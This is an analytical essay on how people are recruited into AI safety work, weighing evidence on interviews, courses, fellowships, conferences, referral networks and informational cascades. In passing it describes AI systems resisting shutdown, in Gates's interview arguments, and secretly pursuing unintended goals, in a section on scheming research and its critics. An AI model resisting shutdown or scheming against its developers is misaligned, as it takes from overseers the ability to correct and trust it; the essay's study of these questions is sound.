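A critic commenting on Kidd's post claimed that by the end of a recent MATS programme, half the fellows couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk. Someone who attended the fourth and eighth cohorts called this "sadly somewhat true" of some people in the eighth, but thought most were very concerned. They had polled fellows about Yudkowsky's new book, and a significant minority seemed to have pre-ordered it. These are impressions from people who may have talked mostly to fellows like themselves.

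Another commenter offered an explanation unrelated to stigma. People who had cared about AI safety for years applied to the first few cohorts, so the later, larger cohorts inevitably had more newcomers.

Kidd replied that the fellows' technical ability had risen steadily, citing mentors' ratings among other measures. But MATS's later analysis found that the ratings were stable, averaging between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in the sixth to ninth cohorts. This is evidence against a collapse in research quality, though mentors may adjust their standards to the fellows they see. The ratings also can't resolve the critic's complaint, because a fellow can run excellent experiments without caring about the risk of AI killing people.

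It isn't obvious that motivation matters, since a safeguard works equally well whether or not its designer was afraid of AI. Motivation matters more when someone chooses what to study, or whether to leave for a better-paid job making AI more powerful (capabilities work). Kidd thinks growth needn't lower quality, because most clever people work elsewhere and until recently academics found it hard to recognise the field as serious research. He would rely on later programmes and funders to keep standards high.

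Recruitment to AI safety can also lead people into capabilities work. One commenter helped with recruitment workshops for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute between 2018 and 2020. The participant they saw change most clearly seemed uninterested in AI safety at first, then decided to work on it, and a few months later left an unrelated job to do capabilities work at OpenAI. The commenter still guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm.

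That single case happened well before the subject became respectable. It shows that interest in AI risk can lead someone to build AI, but not that weaker stigma makes this more common. Such cases would also be hard to count, because safety and capabilities work overlap. The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a 2026 interview with Kidd, describes the line between them as blurred.

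### When did the worry begin?

Fellowships could learn what leads people to apply by asking every applicant when they first became worried about AI, when they first considered working on it, and what had stopped them from applying sooner. If fear of what colleagues would think had been holding people back, many applicants after 2023 should have been worried for years. If ChatGPT was the main cause, most should have become worried recently. If pay was the obstacle, applications should rise when stipends do, even in years when attitudes stay the same.

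Applicants may misremember their reasons, so researchers could also compare university departments. ChatGPT reached every department at once, but only some had a senior professor who signed the extinction statement in May 2023. Researchers could check whether applications from those departments rose more afterwards than applications from the rest. Departments with signatories were probably more concerned to begin with, so the comparison would be convincing only if applications from both groups had been rising at the same rate before the statement.

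The Saudi experiment could also be repeated with doctoral students in machine learning. They would state their own views and guess their colleagues'. A random half would then see the true figures, and all the students would choose between a gift card and a careers call. If 5% of the students who had not seen the figures chose the call, and seeing them raised that to 8%, the experiment would need about 1,060 students in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Following the students for several years would show how many entered safety work and how many went into capabilities.

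Some students might hide their worry even in an anonymous survey. Bursztyn and colleagues checked for this by giving some men three contentious but unstigmatized statements about employment, and giving others the same three plus the one about women. They asked each man only how many statements he agreed with. The difference between the two groups' averages gives the share who agreed with the extra statement, without revealing any one man's answer. That share was 80%, almost the same as the 82% who agreed when asked directly. If AI researchers agreed with an average of 1.9 statements without one about extinction and 2.3 with it, about 40% of them would be worried. If only 25% said so when asked directly, about 15% would still be hiding their worry because of stigma.

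## How well do recruitment methods built on conversation work?

Anonymous surveys can show how many AI researchers are worried, but recruiters to AI safety can't use them to answer the objections of those who aren't. They therefore rely heavily on conversation, in private calls, student groups, courses, conferences and shared offices. Many people say afterwards that such a conversation changed their beliefs, and some say it changed their work. Hardly any organisers have compared these people with similar people who had no such conversation, and the few studies with a comparison group had too few participants, or lost too many, to support firm conclusions.

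### Ninety-seven video calls

In February and March 2022 Vael Gates, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, held private video calls with 97 AI researchers. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates picked 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine learning conferences, and invited the other five on recommendation. The email invitations offered payment and didn't mention AI risk, to avoid attracting only people who already cared about it. Gates recalls that usually fewer than 5% of those invited took part, and that those who did tended to be friendly, sociable people with time to spare.

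In a talk about the project, Gates (2022) describes calls with researchers that lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates first asked what excited and worried each researcher about AI, then when AGI might arrive. Gates then argued that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, that this is dangerous, and that such systems will have a reason to stop people from switching them off. Finally, the two discussed the researcher's objections.

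In *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers*, Shermohammed and Gates (2023) report that researchers were split on both arguments. Those who rejected the first often said that developers would solve the problem in the normal course of their work, or that testing would catch it. Some pointed out that people don't reliably do what others want either. Those who rejected the second expected designers to choose a goal that gave the system no such reason, or expected people or other AI systems to supervise it. Seventeen researchers were more worried about people misusing AI. About a fifth thought AGI would never arrive, most often because they couldn't see how current progress would lead there.

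Of the 55 people who answered a question about working on alignment research themselves, only 13 were potentially interested. Gates tended not to ask researchers who had rejected the arguments, so the share would probably have been lower if Gates had asked all 97. Nearly all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or to have a specific research question or some incentive. Many of the others felt it wasn't their problem to solve, or wanted to see examples in current systems first.

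Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Of these, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15%, or about a dozen people, said it had led them to do something new at work. Gates notes in *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* that none of that dozen had said during the interview that they would be interested in alignment research, though some may not have been asked. People who said at the end of the call that they had changed their minds were much more likely to report a lasting effect. Neither researchers' views on the two arguments nor their expectations about AGI predicted a lasting effect.

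Gates's follow-up questions were very short. One asked for a yes or no on whether the interview had affected people's beliefs, so a researcher who became less worried could have answered yes. "New actions" could mean anything from reading a paper to starting a project. Some researchers may also have given generous answers because the person asking had interviewed them. ChatGPT came out after the follow-up, so it can't explain the answers, but several impressive models had appeared in April and May and may have changed people's beliefs. Nobody asked similar researchers who hadn't been interviewed whether their beliefs had changed too.

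The results may also depend on the interviewer. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates lists friendliness, a decent knowledge of AI and a post at Stanford as things that probably helped. A nervous volunteer with a script might have had less effect, or put people off.

### What researchers would rather read

Gates also helped run a small study, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, in which 28 machine learning researchers rated eight articles and talks on how much they liked them, agreed with them and found them informative. They preferred technical material by other machine learning researchers. They rated a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt highest and a talk on existential risk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lowest. In their comments, many asked for evidence instead of speculation and disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear.

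The exact ranking means little. On a seven-point likeability scale, the researchers gave Steinhardt's posts 5.7 and the next item, a talk by Gates, 5.4. That difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers also knew who had produced each item, and the organisers gave them all the same reading order, so an early item may have affected their view of a later one.

Liking an article is also different from being persuaded by it. One reader of the study pointed out that two of the least popular items, by Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra, were perhaps the most direct about existential risk. Less direct articles might bring more researchers into AI safety, but those researchers might then work on problems that have little to do with catastrophe.

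Field found that a short passage barely changed people's opinions, whereas 24 of the 58 people Gates asked said they had changed their minds about something during the call. These findings don't show that conversation works better than reading, because Field's respondents read for only a few minutes while Gates's talked for most of an hour. Gates also tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have changed their minds. Nobody seems to have run a fair test, which would randomly assign researchers to an hour's call or an hour's reading and ask them all the same questions six months later.

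One clear advantage of conversation over an article is that the recruiter can find out what the objection is. A researcher who thinks testing will catch every problem needs a different answer from one who thinks AGI is impossible. Of the 30 people who told Gates at some point that AGI would never arrive, nine also gave an estimate of when it might. Some of the nine probably reconsidered as they talked.

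### Three hundred calls at about $1,000 each

Gates later founded Arkose, a non-profit that offered one-to-one calls to experienced machine learning professionals and suggested what they could do next. It held calls with 311 people between December 2023 and June 2025, then closed for lack of money. In its closing announcement, Arkose reported that 78% of them said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. More than half of the calls, 179, came from emails to researchers with papers at leading conferences, so Arkose reached people it had no personal connection to.

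But only 52% of participants gave feedback, so about 126 people, or 41% of everyone Arkose talked to, said the call had sped them up. The true share is probably higher, since some people who were pleased with the call won't have filled in the form, but those who found it useless had even less reason to.

Most of the expected acceleration was also modest. In an earlier breakdown of 86 responses, Arkose reported that 53 people expected to move up to three months faster, 12 expected to move three to twelve months faster, and three expected a significant career change. These were people's predictions of their own behaviour. Arkose later put its costs at around $1,000 per call. At that price, the 161 calls held by the time of the breakdown would have cost about $54,000 per person who expected a significant change, not counting any who gave no feedback.

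That might be good value if one of the three was a professor who redirected a laboratory, but not if all three would have changed course anyway. Arkose sent participants another form after six months, but said that concern for their privacy made it hard to share individual successes. Funders gave Arkose little feedback about why they declined to support it. Arkose guessed that they may have feared a call that went badly would put senior researchers off AI safety.

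### A plea to the laid-off

Arkose approached researchers who had published papers, while a more recent attempt reached people who might not have been on any recruiter's list. On 22 May 2026, a former Google employee who organises effective altruists in San Francisco posted a "Plea to the Laid-off" on LinkedIn, and BlueDot gave a small grant to run it as an advertisement for 12 days. LinkedIn displayed the post about 118,000 times. Within a day, 27 people had booked a call. The organiser then replaced the booking calendar with a form, which 13 more people filled in.

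About 11 of the 27 calls had taken place by 2 June. Some people cancelled or didn't turn up, and one caller couldn't remember why they had booked. The organiser had expected callers who were already convinced and needed advice on where to apply, but many wanted to know what AI safety was. People who had worked in trust and safety, which deals with abuse and harmful content on online platforms, assumed that AI safety was the same job applied to chatbots. One father brought up a teenager's suicide. Another caller no longer cared much about money and wanted more fulfilling work, but wasn't sure that a background in data science was enough.

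The organiser tried showing callers the usual guides and job boards, and found that newcomers couldn't make sense of them without someone to explain the field. Newcomers also need different kinds of help. In early 2021, AI Safety Support surveyed people interested in the field. Academics were more likely to want reading lists and project ideas, while people in industry were more likely to want jobs, internships and fellowships. Many more programmes exist now, so their answers might be different.

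By July at least five people had applied to BlueDot's courses because of the post, one mid-career manager had won a place on a security residency, and a candidate for an operations job had reached the late interview stages. The organiser did not report that anyone had started a job in the field by then. That is a reasonable result for one post and a few days of calls, but some of these people would probably have looked into AI safety anyway, because they had just lost their jobs or feared losing them and AI was in the news every day. The post spread partly through the organiser's existing contacts, so some callers already had some connection to the community.

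### Reading groups and the BlueDot courses

University groups and discussion courses cover the middle steps of entering the field, from taking AI risk seriously to getting some training. A typical format is the *Introductory fellowship*, in which three to ten people meet weekly for six to ten weeks to discuss set readings. Some organisers deliberately make friends with participants. In *Running a Project-Based Intro Fellowship*, one organiser describes leaving time to chat before and after meetings and credits a co-organiser with arranging pub nights, dinners and study sessions.

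People named university groups more often than any other influence in the funder's 2023 survey, but no group seems to have published what share of its members entered AI safety. Organisers of a similar programme, an eight-week discussion group on effective altruism in the Philippines in 2020, counted 31 sign-ups and 15 graduates. They credited the group with producing two student leaders and three new volunteers, among other results. Nobody reported what happened to the 16 people who didn't finish.

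The course provider BlueDot now advertises that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months. Thomas-Walters (2026), an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, examined 17 training programmes for *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* and complains that BlueDot doesn't define an impactful role or explain how it got the figure.

BlueDot's older figures for its 2022 alignment course are more informative. It found that 123 participants, 37% of the total, were later working roughly full-time on AI safety, including 18 who were already doing so when the course began. BlueDot estimated from a 2024 survey and participants' 2022 career plans that 20 people, about 6% of everyone who took the course, would not have been in the field without it.

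BlueDot believes it helped the other 85 to have an impact sooner, which could still be valuable. But a reader who saw only the 37% figure would think the course had recruited six times as many people as BlueDot believes it did. The figure of 20 is also uncertain, because it relies partly on participants' own accounts. Jamie Bernardi, who ran the course, wrote in 2024 that people take it because they are already interested, so organisers can never know which later steps it caused.

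Ruth would count as a success for her evening course, whose records wouldn't show how much Dan had helped her.

### Conferences, retreats and career calls

Much of the programme at effective altruism conferences consists of one-to-one meetings. SEADS, a group of Swiss data scientists, analysed feedback from these events between 2016 and 2020 and found that whether participants would recommend a conference was more closely linked to feeling welcome and meeting new people than to enjoying the talks. Participants evidently valued the conversation, but people can enjoy a conference without changing jobs afterwards.

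The best attempt to find out what people did afterwards is *Case control survey of EAGx attendees* by Fodor and Tidmarsh (2024), who helped to organise the conference it studied, held in Australia in 2023. They surveyed attendees and non-attendees before the conference and again six months later. The attendees' attitudes and behaviour didn't change detectably more than the non-attendees' did.

The study was too small to rule out a useful effect. Willem Sleegers calculated that, with about 40 people in each group, it had roughly a 23% chance of detecting a difference as large as the apparent one. About 200 in each group would have raised that chance to 80%. Around 40% of participants dropped out before the second survey. The attendees had also started out with more friends in the movement and had been to more events, so a conference could hardly have made some of them more involved.

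The team that supports these conferences replied that most of the conferences' value probably comes from a few people who find a job or a collaborator. That is plausible. Max, for example, went to a retreat and met the person who offered him a teaching post. But a survey of averages would miss such cases, so the organisers would need to count them to learn how common they are. One commenter on the study said that their first conference had changed their career and their second had mattered much less, which suggests studying newcomers first. Even less is known about retreats, since nobody seems to have compared people who attended one with people who didn't.

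Career advice calls usually come later, when someone is considering a career or looking for a job. *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* describes tests of an online careers course and of one-to-one calls, each against a control group. Participants in the online course did better on some measures, such as career plans. The calls had an effect of similar size on career plans, but it could have been due to chance. Neither service clearly changed people's attitudes. Dropout rates also differed between the groups, so the people who remained may not have been comparable.

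80,000 Hours gives the best-known calls of this kind. Thomas-Walters found that it had at least considered whom an employer would have hired otherwise, which the other programmes ignore. If Amira hires Ruth instead of an equally good applicant, Ruth has a new career but the field has no more people in it. 80,000 Hours also recommends candidates to employers directly, and it reported 15 cases in which an employer hired someone it wasn't otherwise considering. Those cases came from its headhunting, so they are weak evidence of whether its advice calls work. Even in those cases, the employer might have found somebody just as good a month later.

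### Offices, fellowships and the alumni who didn't reply

Residential fellowships and shared offices put people in daily contact with researchers and mainly serve the last two steps, training and getting a job. In Berkeley, a centre called Constellation houses several safety organisations and runs fellowships in the same building. The research organisation GovAI tried shared desks and networking events in London in 2025. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) names Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute among the places its alumni went. This list shows that some alumni did well, but not how many others are still looking for work.

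MATS, which has published more than most programmes, received 123 responses to its latest alumni survey, from the third quarter of 2025. In the MATS (2026) table of nine cohorts, between 83% and 100% of respondents had worked at an AI safety organisation, but the accompanying summary gives a range of 50% to 80% or more. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to respond, and regards the results as an upper bound on its impact. Asked how the programme had helped, 32 people named better research skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. Connections and references seem to have mattered about as much as anything the fellows learned.

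MATS reported that 61% of fellows who stayed on after the main programme in spring 2024 were working full-time on AI safety within five months. In an earlier survey of its first four cohorts, MATS found that 78% of respondents were working on alignment, either in a job or independently.

Only 72 people answered that earlier survey, 46% of those cohorts, and about 56 of them were working on alignment. If none of the roughly 85 who didn't reply were doing so, the share among all alumni would be 36%, and if all of them were, it would be 90%. The survey alone can't narrow that range much, but LinkedIn could, because many people list their employer there whether or not they answer surveys.

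Other fellowships advertise similar rates. Thomas-Walters found that LASR Labs claims 90% of its alumni work in AI safety or security, and that Talos, a European policy fellowship, claims 70% (58 of 83 people). Both figures appeared in recruitment or fundraising material, where an organisation has an incentive to choose its most flattering number.

### Comparing fellows with those who just missed out

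Even an accurate placement rate can mislead, because fellowships choose the applicants most likely to succeed. Suppose one fellowship takes 100 people with excellent research records. Seventy would have found safety jobs within two years without it, and 80 do with it. Another takes 100 beginners, of whom five would have found such jobs without it, and 30 do with it. The first fellowship has a much higher placement rate, 80% compared with 30%, but it added only 10 people to the field, while the second added 25.

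The MATS fellows may be closer to the first group. According to Thomas-Walters, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that keen might well have found another way into the field. Some fellows have also been through several programmes, each of which can count them as a success. Chris Clay traced the careers of 647 alumni of nine fellowships and found that 139 had done at least one other fellowship.

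None of the 17 programmes that Thomas-Walters examined had published a comparison with people who didn't take part. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results. Only AI Safety Camp, which has a small budget, had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. The assessors warned that the camp attracts people who are already interested, so those who later made rapid progress may not have needed it. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the camp had commissioned the assessment because it was struggling to raise money, and that Coefficient Giving has assessed MATS in detail but never published the results.

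Thomas-Walters suggests pooling data from several programmes to compare applicants who just got in with those who just missed out. Researchers could make a similar comparison using applicants' friends. All the programmes score applicants and keep their contact details, and researchers could look up who works in AI safety eighteen months later without surveying anyone. Scores near the cut-off are a poor guide to ability. When a senior researcher looked back at early ratings of 60 junior safety researchers, the two who had performed best had been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

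Someone who selects applicants for ML4Good, which runs AI safety training camps, objected that comparing people near the cut-off would reveal nothing about the best participants. In their experience, the top three out of 15 often achieve more than the other 12 together. Thomas-Walters answered that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to enter the field without help. Both could be right, in which case a funder could use the comparison to decide whether to pay for ten more places, but not whether the programme should exist.

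Kidd's main objection was that MATS aims to get talented people into safety work quickly, and doesn't claim that all of them would otherwise have done something else. But researchers could also use a comparison group to test whether MATS speeds up entry, by recording how long each applicant took to find a first job in the field. He was more reluctant to admit applicants at random, as some readers proposed, because mentors volunteer their time and want to choose whom they work with. He also believes that AGI may be only a few years away and that a weaker cohort would be a serious loss.

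In response to the criticism, ML4Good published an impact assessment that it had previously used only to apply for funding, along with its costs and its survey's response rate. It also said it would aim to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort.

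## What are the drawbacks of recruiting through friends?

A field that recruits through friends will miss many people who never apply because nobody they know has mentioned it, including some who would have been good at the work. ML4Good can follow up the applicants it rejects from its camp, but not these people. Recruiting through friends may also bring in people who believe in AI risk mainly because their friends do. Critics of AI safety make both complaints, and there is some evidence for each, but nobody seems to have measured either problem across the field.

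### Seventy men and thirty women

In 2001 the sociologists Miller McPherson, Lynn Smith-Lovin and James Cook reviewed many studies of who knows whom. In every kind of relationship, from marriage to work, people tended to know others like themselves. Race and ethnicity created the strongest divides, followed, in roughly this order, by age, religion, education, occupation and sex.

Suppose an organisation employs 70 men and 30 women, although equal numbers of men and women outside it could do the work. Each employee refers one person. If the men refer men four times in five and the women refer men and women equally often, the men will refer 56 men and the women will refer 15, so 71 of the 100 people referred will be men. An organisation that hired only from such referrals would stay about 70% male indefinitely, even if nobody in it preferred working with men. If the women also referred women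 four times in five, the male share would fall to 62% in the first round and 57% in the second.

The economists Lori Beaman, Niall Keleher and Jeremy Magruder found a similar imbalance when they ran a recruitment drive for a firm in Malawi. Men referred few women, although they could find qualified women when the researchers asked for them. Women's referrals didn't make up the difference.

The same arithmetic applies to age, home city and membership of effective altruism. But reducing personal contact wouldn't necessarily help the people referrals leave out. Women are more likely than men to have first heard of effective altruism from someone they know, so a movement that relied on podcasts and blogs instead might reach even fewer women.

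### What employers gain

In 2015 the economist Stephen Burks and three co-authors published an analysis of personnel records from nine large firms in trucking, call centres and technology. The firms were more likely to hire applicants referred by an employee, although those applicants had similar skills to the others. Referred workers did about as well as the rest on most measures, but referred truckers had fewer accidents and referred technology workers produced more patents. Referred workers were also much less likely to quit. In trucking and call centres, where the economists could calculate profits, referred workers brought in substantially more profit, mainly because they stayed longer and cost less to recruit.

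An earlier version of the analysis found that workers tended to refer people who behaved like them, so unsafe truckers referred other unsafe truckers. A firm that wants good recruits would do better to ask its best employees for referrals than to ask everyone.

A small AI safety organisation has even more reason to value a friend's opinion of an applicant. If it has ten staff, it loses a tenth of its workforce when one resigns. It may also worry that a recruit will gain skills there and then leave to make AI more powerful, and a friend may know more about the applicant's motives than an interviewer can learn in an hour.

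However, Burks and his co-authors measured what the employer gained. If every organisation in a field hires its employees' friends, each may save money while all miss a better candidate whom none of their staff has met. Nobody seems to have done a similar analysis in AI safety, where the quality of research is also harder to measure than the number of road accidents.

### 670 applications for one job

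AI safety employers advise applicants to attend events and get to know people, especially in Washington, according to 80,000 Hours' *Survey results*, which covers the 38 heads of organisations surveyed in 2025. The respondents emphasised publishing work at least as much, because employers need to know that an applicant can do the job. Someone in Leeds with no contacts can publish a good analysis but would find it hard to attend events in Washington.

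Several respondents also said that talented people, or people with one to three years of relevant experience, might need only a BlueDot course or a fellowship to qualify for jobs outside technical research. They had trouble finding people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI. That may be partly because the field recruits heavily through circles in California and England, though such people may also be scarce everywhere.

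Applicants describe a difficult hiring process. In interviews published in 2026, 18 professionals talked about trying to move into AI safety, and seven people who lead organisations or help them hire talked about the applicants. The professionals had an average of 15 years of experience in fields such as law, government, technology and health care. One applied for a job managing a small team and went through eight stages in eight months, including two work tests that took eight hours in total. Another reached the final interview and found that the interviewer didn't know what the applicant had submitted earlier.

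One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. Reading them all would take under six hours at 30 seconds each, which is how long one interviewee said a CV gets, and about 56 hours at five minutes each. An employer with that many CVs has a strong incentive to start with names that a colleague recognises.

Five people on the hiring side described questions about applicants' values that instead tested how well they knew the community, by covering which events they had attended, which programmes they had joined and whether they used the right vocabulary. Such questions could favour a student who had spent a term in a reading group over a civil servant who had worried about AI for years. Three organisations had trouble judging qualifications from outside the field, and nine applicants didn't know what employers were looking for. One of these applicants said that "there are gates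 and keys and locks that you don't understand".

A reader with more than 20 years in public health added that several people in AI safety had told them former government employees were too rigid for the field. The reader's own work had often involved making decisions about new problems with little information, as work in AI policy does.

Applicants may also be reluctant to complain. One interviewee held back criticism of an organisation because it was their referee and was in close touch with other possible employers. A manager who hires mostly within a small circle may therefore not hear about problems.

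These interviews probably overstate the problem. Most of the professionals volunteered after reading the interviewers' earlier article on AI safety hiring, and people with a grievance were more likely to volunteer. Nobody checked whether the unsuccessful applicants would have done the work well. Some of the complaints are also about long series of tests rather than friendship. Employers need these tests when they can't ask a friend about an applicant, so a field that stopped relying on contacts might put more people through them.

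### Outside the usual cities and ages

Distance keeps some people out regardless of whom they know. Some employers have work tests that require several days in person, which is difficult for anyone who needs a visa or can't get away from another job. Some policy work has to happen in Washington or Brussels because the officials are there, but that doesn't explain why so much technical research takes place in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Transformer reports that this concentration blurs the line between personal and professional relationships, and that some researchers live with, date and socialise online with only one another.

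Age matters too, because the field's best-organised routes are for students. The fellowships that follow university groups mostly select for research ability. In April 2026, a field-builder reviewed the published evidence on hiring and found no equally large route for people in mid-career. Employers looking for senior operations staff seemed to have to choose between committed beginners and experienced people who didn't share the mission. The field-builder also concluded that personal connections looked like the most promising way for non-researchers to get a first job.

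That conclusion is uncertain because the reviewer had been in AI safety for only four months and relied heavily on documents from a few organisations. Still, it fits what the professionals said. Seven had reached a point where they could no longer justify the effort. At least three had left secure, well-paid jobs to try. Others knew people who couldn't afford to, since much of the work that helps an outsider get noticed pays little or nothing.

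A colleague at the next desk to Ruth might test software just as well and worry just as much about AI, but never have met Dan. Ruth's application got a proper reading because Dan wrote to Amira. The colleague might have to publish several projects and go to two conferences to get the same attention. Fairer hiring would give the colleague a better chance of a job, but it wouldn't create more jobs, and a completely open contest would still turn down 669 of 670 applicants.

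### Wrong two times in seven

Friends can also spread mistakes. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how sensible people who learn from one another can all end up making the wrong choice, a process they called an informational cascade.

In a simple version, people decide one after another whether AI safety is worth a career. Suppose there is a right answer, and each person's own evidence has a two-in-three chance of pointing to it. Everyone can see what earlier people chose, but not why. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

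The first person follows her own evidence. The second does the same if his evidence supports her choice, and tosses a coin if it doesn't. Suppose that both choose to enter the field, but the third person's evidence favors staying out. The first choice is evidence for entering at odds of 2 to 1. The second is weaker evidence, with odds of only 5 to 4, because it may have come from a coin toss. The third person's own evidence points the other way at 2 to 1. Multiplying these odds gives 2 × 5/4 × 1/2 = 5/4, so entering still looks like the better choice, and she enters. She would have entered whatever her evidence was, so her choice gives the people after her no new information, and they all enter too, whatever their own evidence.

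The first two people's choices can turn out in three ways:

| First two choices | Probability | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 5/9 | Everyone else chooses correctly |
| Both wrong | 2/9 | Everyone else chooses wrongly |
| One right, one wrong | 2/9 | Their evidence cancels out, and the third person is in the same position as the first |

Since a split only starts the process again, the group ends up wrong with probability (2/9) ÷ (5/9 + 2/9) = 2/7, or about 29%. One person deciding alone would be wrong 33% of the time, so a group of any size does barely better than a single member. If 25 people instead formed their opinions independently and voted, the majority would be wrong only about 4% of the time. In 95% of cases, everyone after the fourth person copies the others, so a community of a thousand may be relying on the opinions of its first few members.

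### When friends explain their reasons

Friends usually learn each other's reasons as well as their choices. Dan can tell Ruth which article worried him, she can check its claims, and he can answer her objections. If all 25 people shared their evidence honestly, the group could do as well as the independent vote. The model leaves out this advantage of recruiting through long conversations.

Talking helps less if everyone has the same reasons. Suppose the 25 people take their opinions from five essays, with five people repeating each essay, and each essay is right two times in three. The majority will then be wrong about 21% of the time, as often as if there were only five people, each repeating a different essay.

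One candid sceptic can break a cascade. In the example above, everyone else's choices give odds of only 5 to 2 in favour of entering. If someone then publicly reports evidence for staying out, the odds fall to 5 to 4, and the next person whose own evidence favours staying out will stay out. A group that makes sceptics unwelcome therefore loses its easiest way of finding out that it is wrong.

The model also understates the problems with recruitment by assuming that people can see who chose not to enter as well as who did. Ruth meets the colleagues Dan has made in AI safety, but not the people who read the same article and stayed at the bank. Even if half of all readers found the argument weak, nearly everyone she discusses it with may find it strong. She may also want her friends to like her, whereas the people in the model care only about being right.

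### Forums, jobs and the same few authors

The fullest academic attempt to describe how beliefs spread in the field is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors. It argues that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. In its hypothetical example, a computer science student gets her friends, her career and her view of the evidence from one community. She joins a campus group to find like-minded people, reads *Superintelligence*, follows debates on forums and takes a job building language models. In her spare time she reads papers from the same forums about how to make those models safe.

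*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes this work as an ethnography that notes the community's heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a risk that its members will all think alike. An ethnography can show how a belief spreads, but not that people believe it on too little evidence, which would require comparing the community's claims with what turned out to be true.

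A team of researchers quoted in Transformer fears that research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend, is repeating the mistakes of scientists who studied language in apes 50 years ago. The team says that a small set of overlapping authors in a "tight-knit community" writes most of the papers claiming to find scheming, and that people already worried about AI may read too much into what a model does. These critics take the risk seriously and want stricter experiments. Their argument is a reason to check the papers carefully, but the authors' friendships don't show that any particular result is false.

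### Free boba at Stanford

The recruitment of students has drawn the most public criticism. *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023), a Washington Post investigation from July 2023 reprinted by the Anchorage Daily News, describes a well-funded system. AI safety groups had appeared on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe in a year and a half. Open Philanthropy's university fellowship paid some undergraduate leaders as much as $80,000 a year, with up to $100,000 more for their groups' expenses. Open Philanthropy had also given Stanford more than $1.5 million in grants for an initiative on existential risk.

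Gabriel Mukobi, who helped organise Stanford's group, at first found the idea of AI wiping out humanity hard to believe. He changed his mind after joining the university's effective altruism club and watching AI improve. He then planned to recruit many students and steer the most promising into further training. To protect the group's reputation, he wrote, "we'll prioritize students and avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors".

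That choice shows how stigma can make a group insular. Mukobi had reason to expect some professors to think the subject disreputable. But those professors were also the people on campus best able to spot a bad technical argument, and the students he approached instead knew far less about AI.

Critics told the Post that the movement was unscientific and sounded almost like a religion. Timnit Gebru, who used to help lead Google's work on AI ethics, said the movement had "hijacked" the conversation and drawn attention away from harms such as racist algorithms. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy replied that the funder had chosen to work on these risks partly because others dismissed them as speculative and neglected them, and that its work on pandemics had also seemed theoretical before the coronavirus.

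The recruiters don't seem to have hidden what they were recruiting for. Mukobi's email to students didn't mention effective altruism, but it said that failure could mean human extinction. It also offered free boba tea, which seems harmless. 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026) reports that a revived effective altruism club at the University of Pennsylvania had cheap pizza at its first meeting, and describes the meeting as much like any other club's.

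The salaries are more troubling. A student who earns $80,000 a year for leading a group has a financial reason not to decide that the group is wrong, and its members will look to her for an honest account of the evidence. The Post gives the maximum payment but not how many students received it or how many members went on to work in AI safety. The article's tone also calls for some caution. According to *Washington Post article about EA university groups*, the Post's original subtitle said that a billionaire-backed movement was recruiting students "to fight killer AI".

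Paul Edwards, who taught a Stanford class on human extinction, complained that online forums were replacing expert review and creating an "alternate universe" without academics. By the end of the article he thought there should be room to study AI safety, though he still considered climate change a bigger threat. He also said a researcher would soon teach the subject as an ordinary course in the computer science department.

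### "Phew, they didn't notice anything"

*Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* warns that some people in reading groups skim the texts, or notice that they are confused, and leave believing the conclusions anyway. The post also considers the possibility that this may do little harm, since people might do useful work without being able to explain for themselves why AI safety matters. That is more plausible for someone who runs an office than for someone who chooses which research to do.

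In 2022 Ada-Maaria Hyvärinen described what it is like to be recruited through friends. She was a data scientist in Finland with a master's degree and several years' experience in machine learning, and helped organise the country's effective altruists. Many of her friends worried about AI risk. For years she avoided forming an opinion about it, first by saying she hadn't read enough and then by deciding she wasn't talented enough to help.

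Meanwhile, other people were forming opinions by watching Hyvärinen. One friend told her that they had started taking AI risk less seriously because she knew about AI and didn't seem to think it was important. But Hyvärinen had not yet worked out what she thought. Her friend had treated her hesitation as an expert's judgment, much as the third person in a cascade treats a coin toss as evidence.

She then read the books her friends recommended. *Superintelligence* made her take the risk less seriously, because it discussed AI systems that aliens in other universes might have built. She liked Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* much better, but still wasn't convinced. When she asked her friends what had persuaded them, most said they had always thought the subject was important and had started reading for that reason. At least in her circle, this looks more like selection of people who already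 cared about the subject than persuasion by the books.

Hyvärinen also joined an online course on AI safety. She noticed that she was playing a version of herself who used the right slang, referred to the right essays and spoke of AI safety as something "we" should work on. After meetings she felt a "phew, they didn't notice anything" kind of relief. She found that arguments changed the views of the person she was pretending to be, but not her own.

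She was afraid of both answers, because if AI risk was real, almost everyone who had taught her about AI was wrong, and if it wasn't, the movement she loved had made an enormous mistake and she might have to leave it. Eventually she asked her friends whether they would still like her if she gave up on the question and assumed that AI risk was unimportant. They said yes, at least as long as she didn't actively work against AI safety, and told her that plenty of people had vague opinions. She concluded that the pressure to have a coherent view had come mostly from herself.

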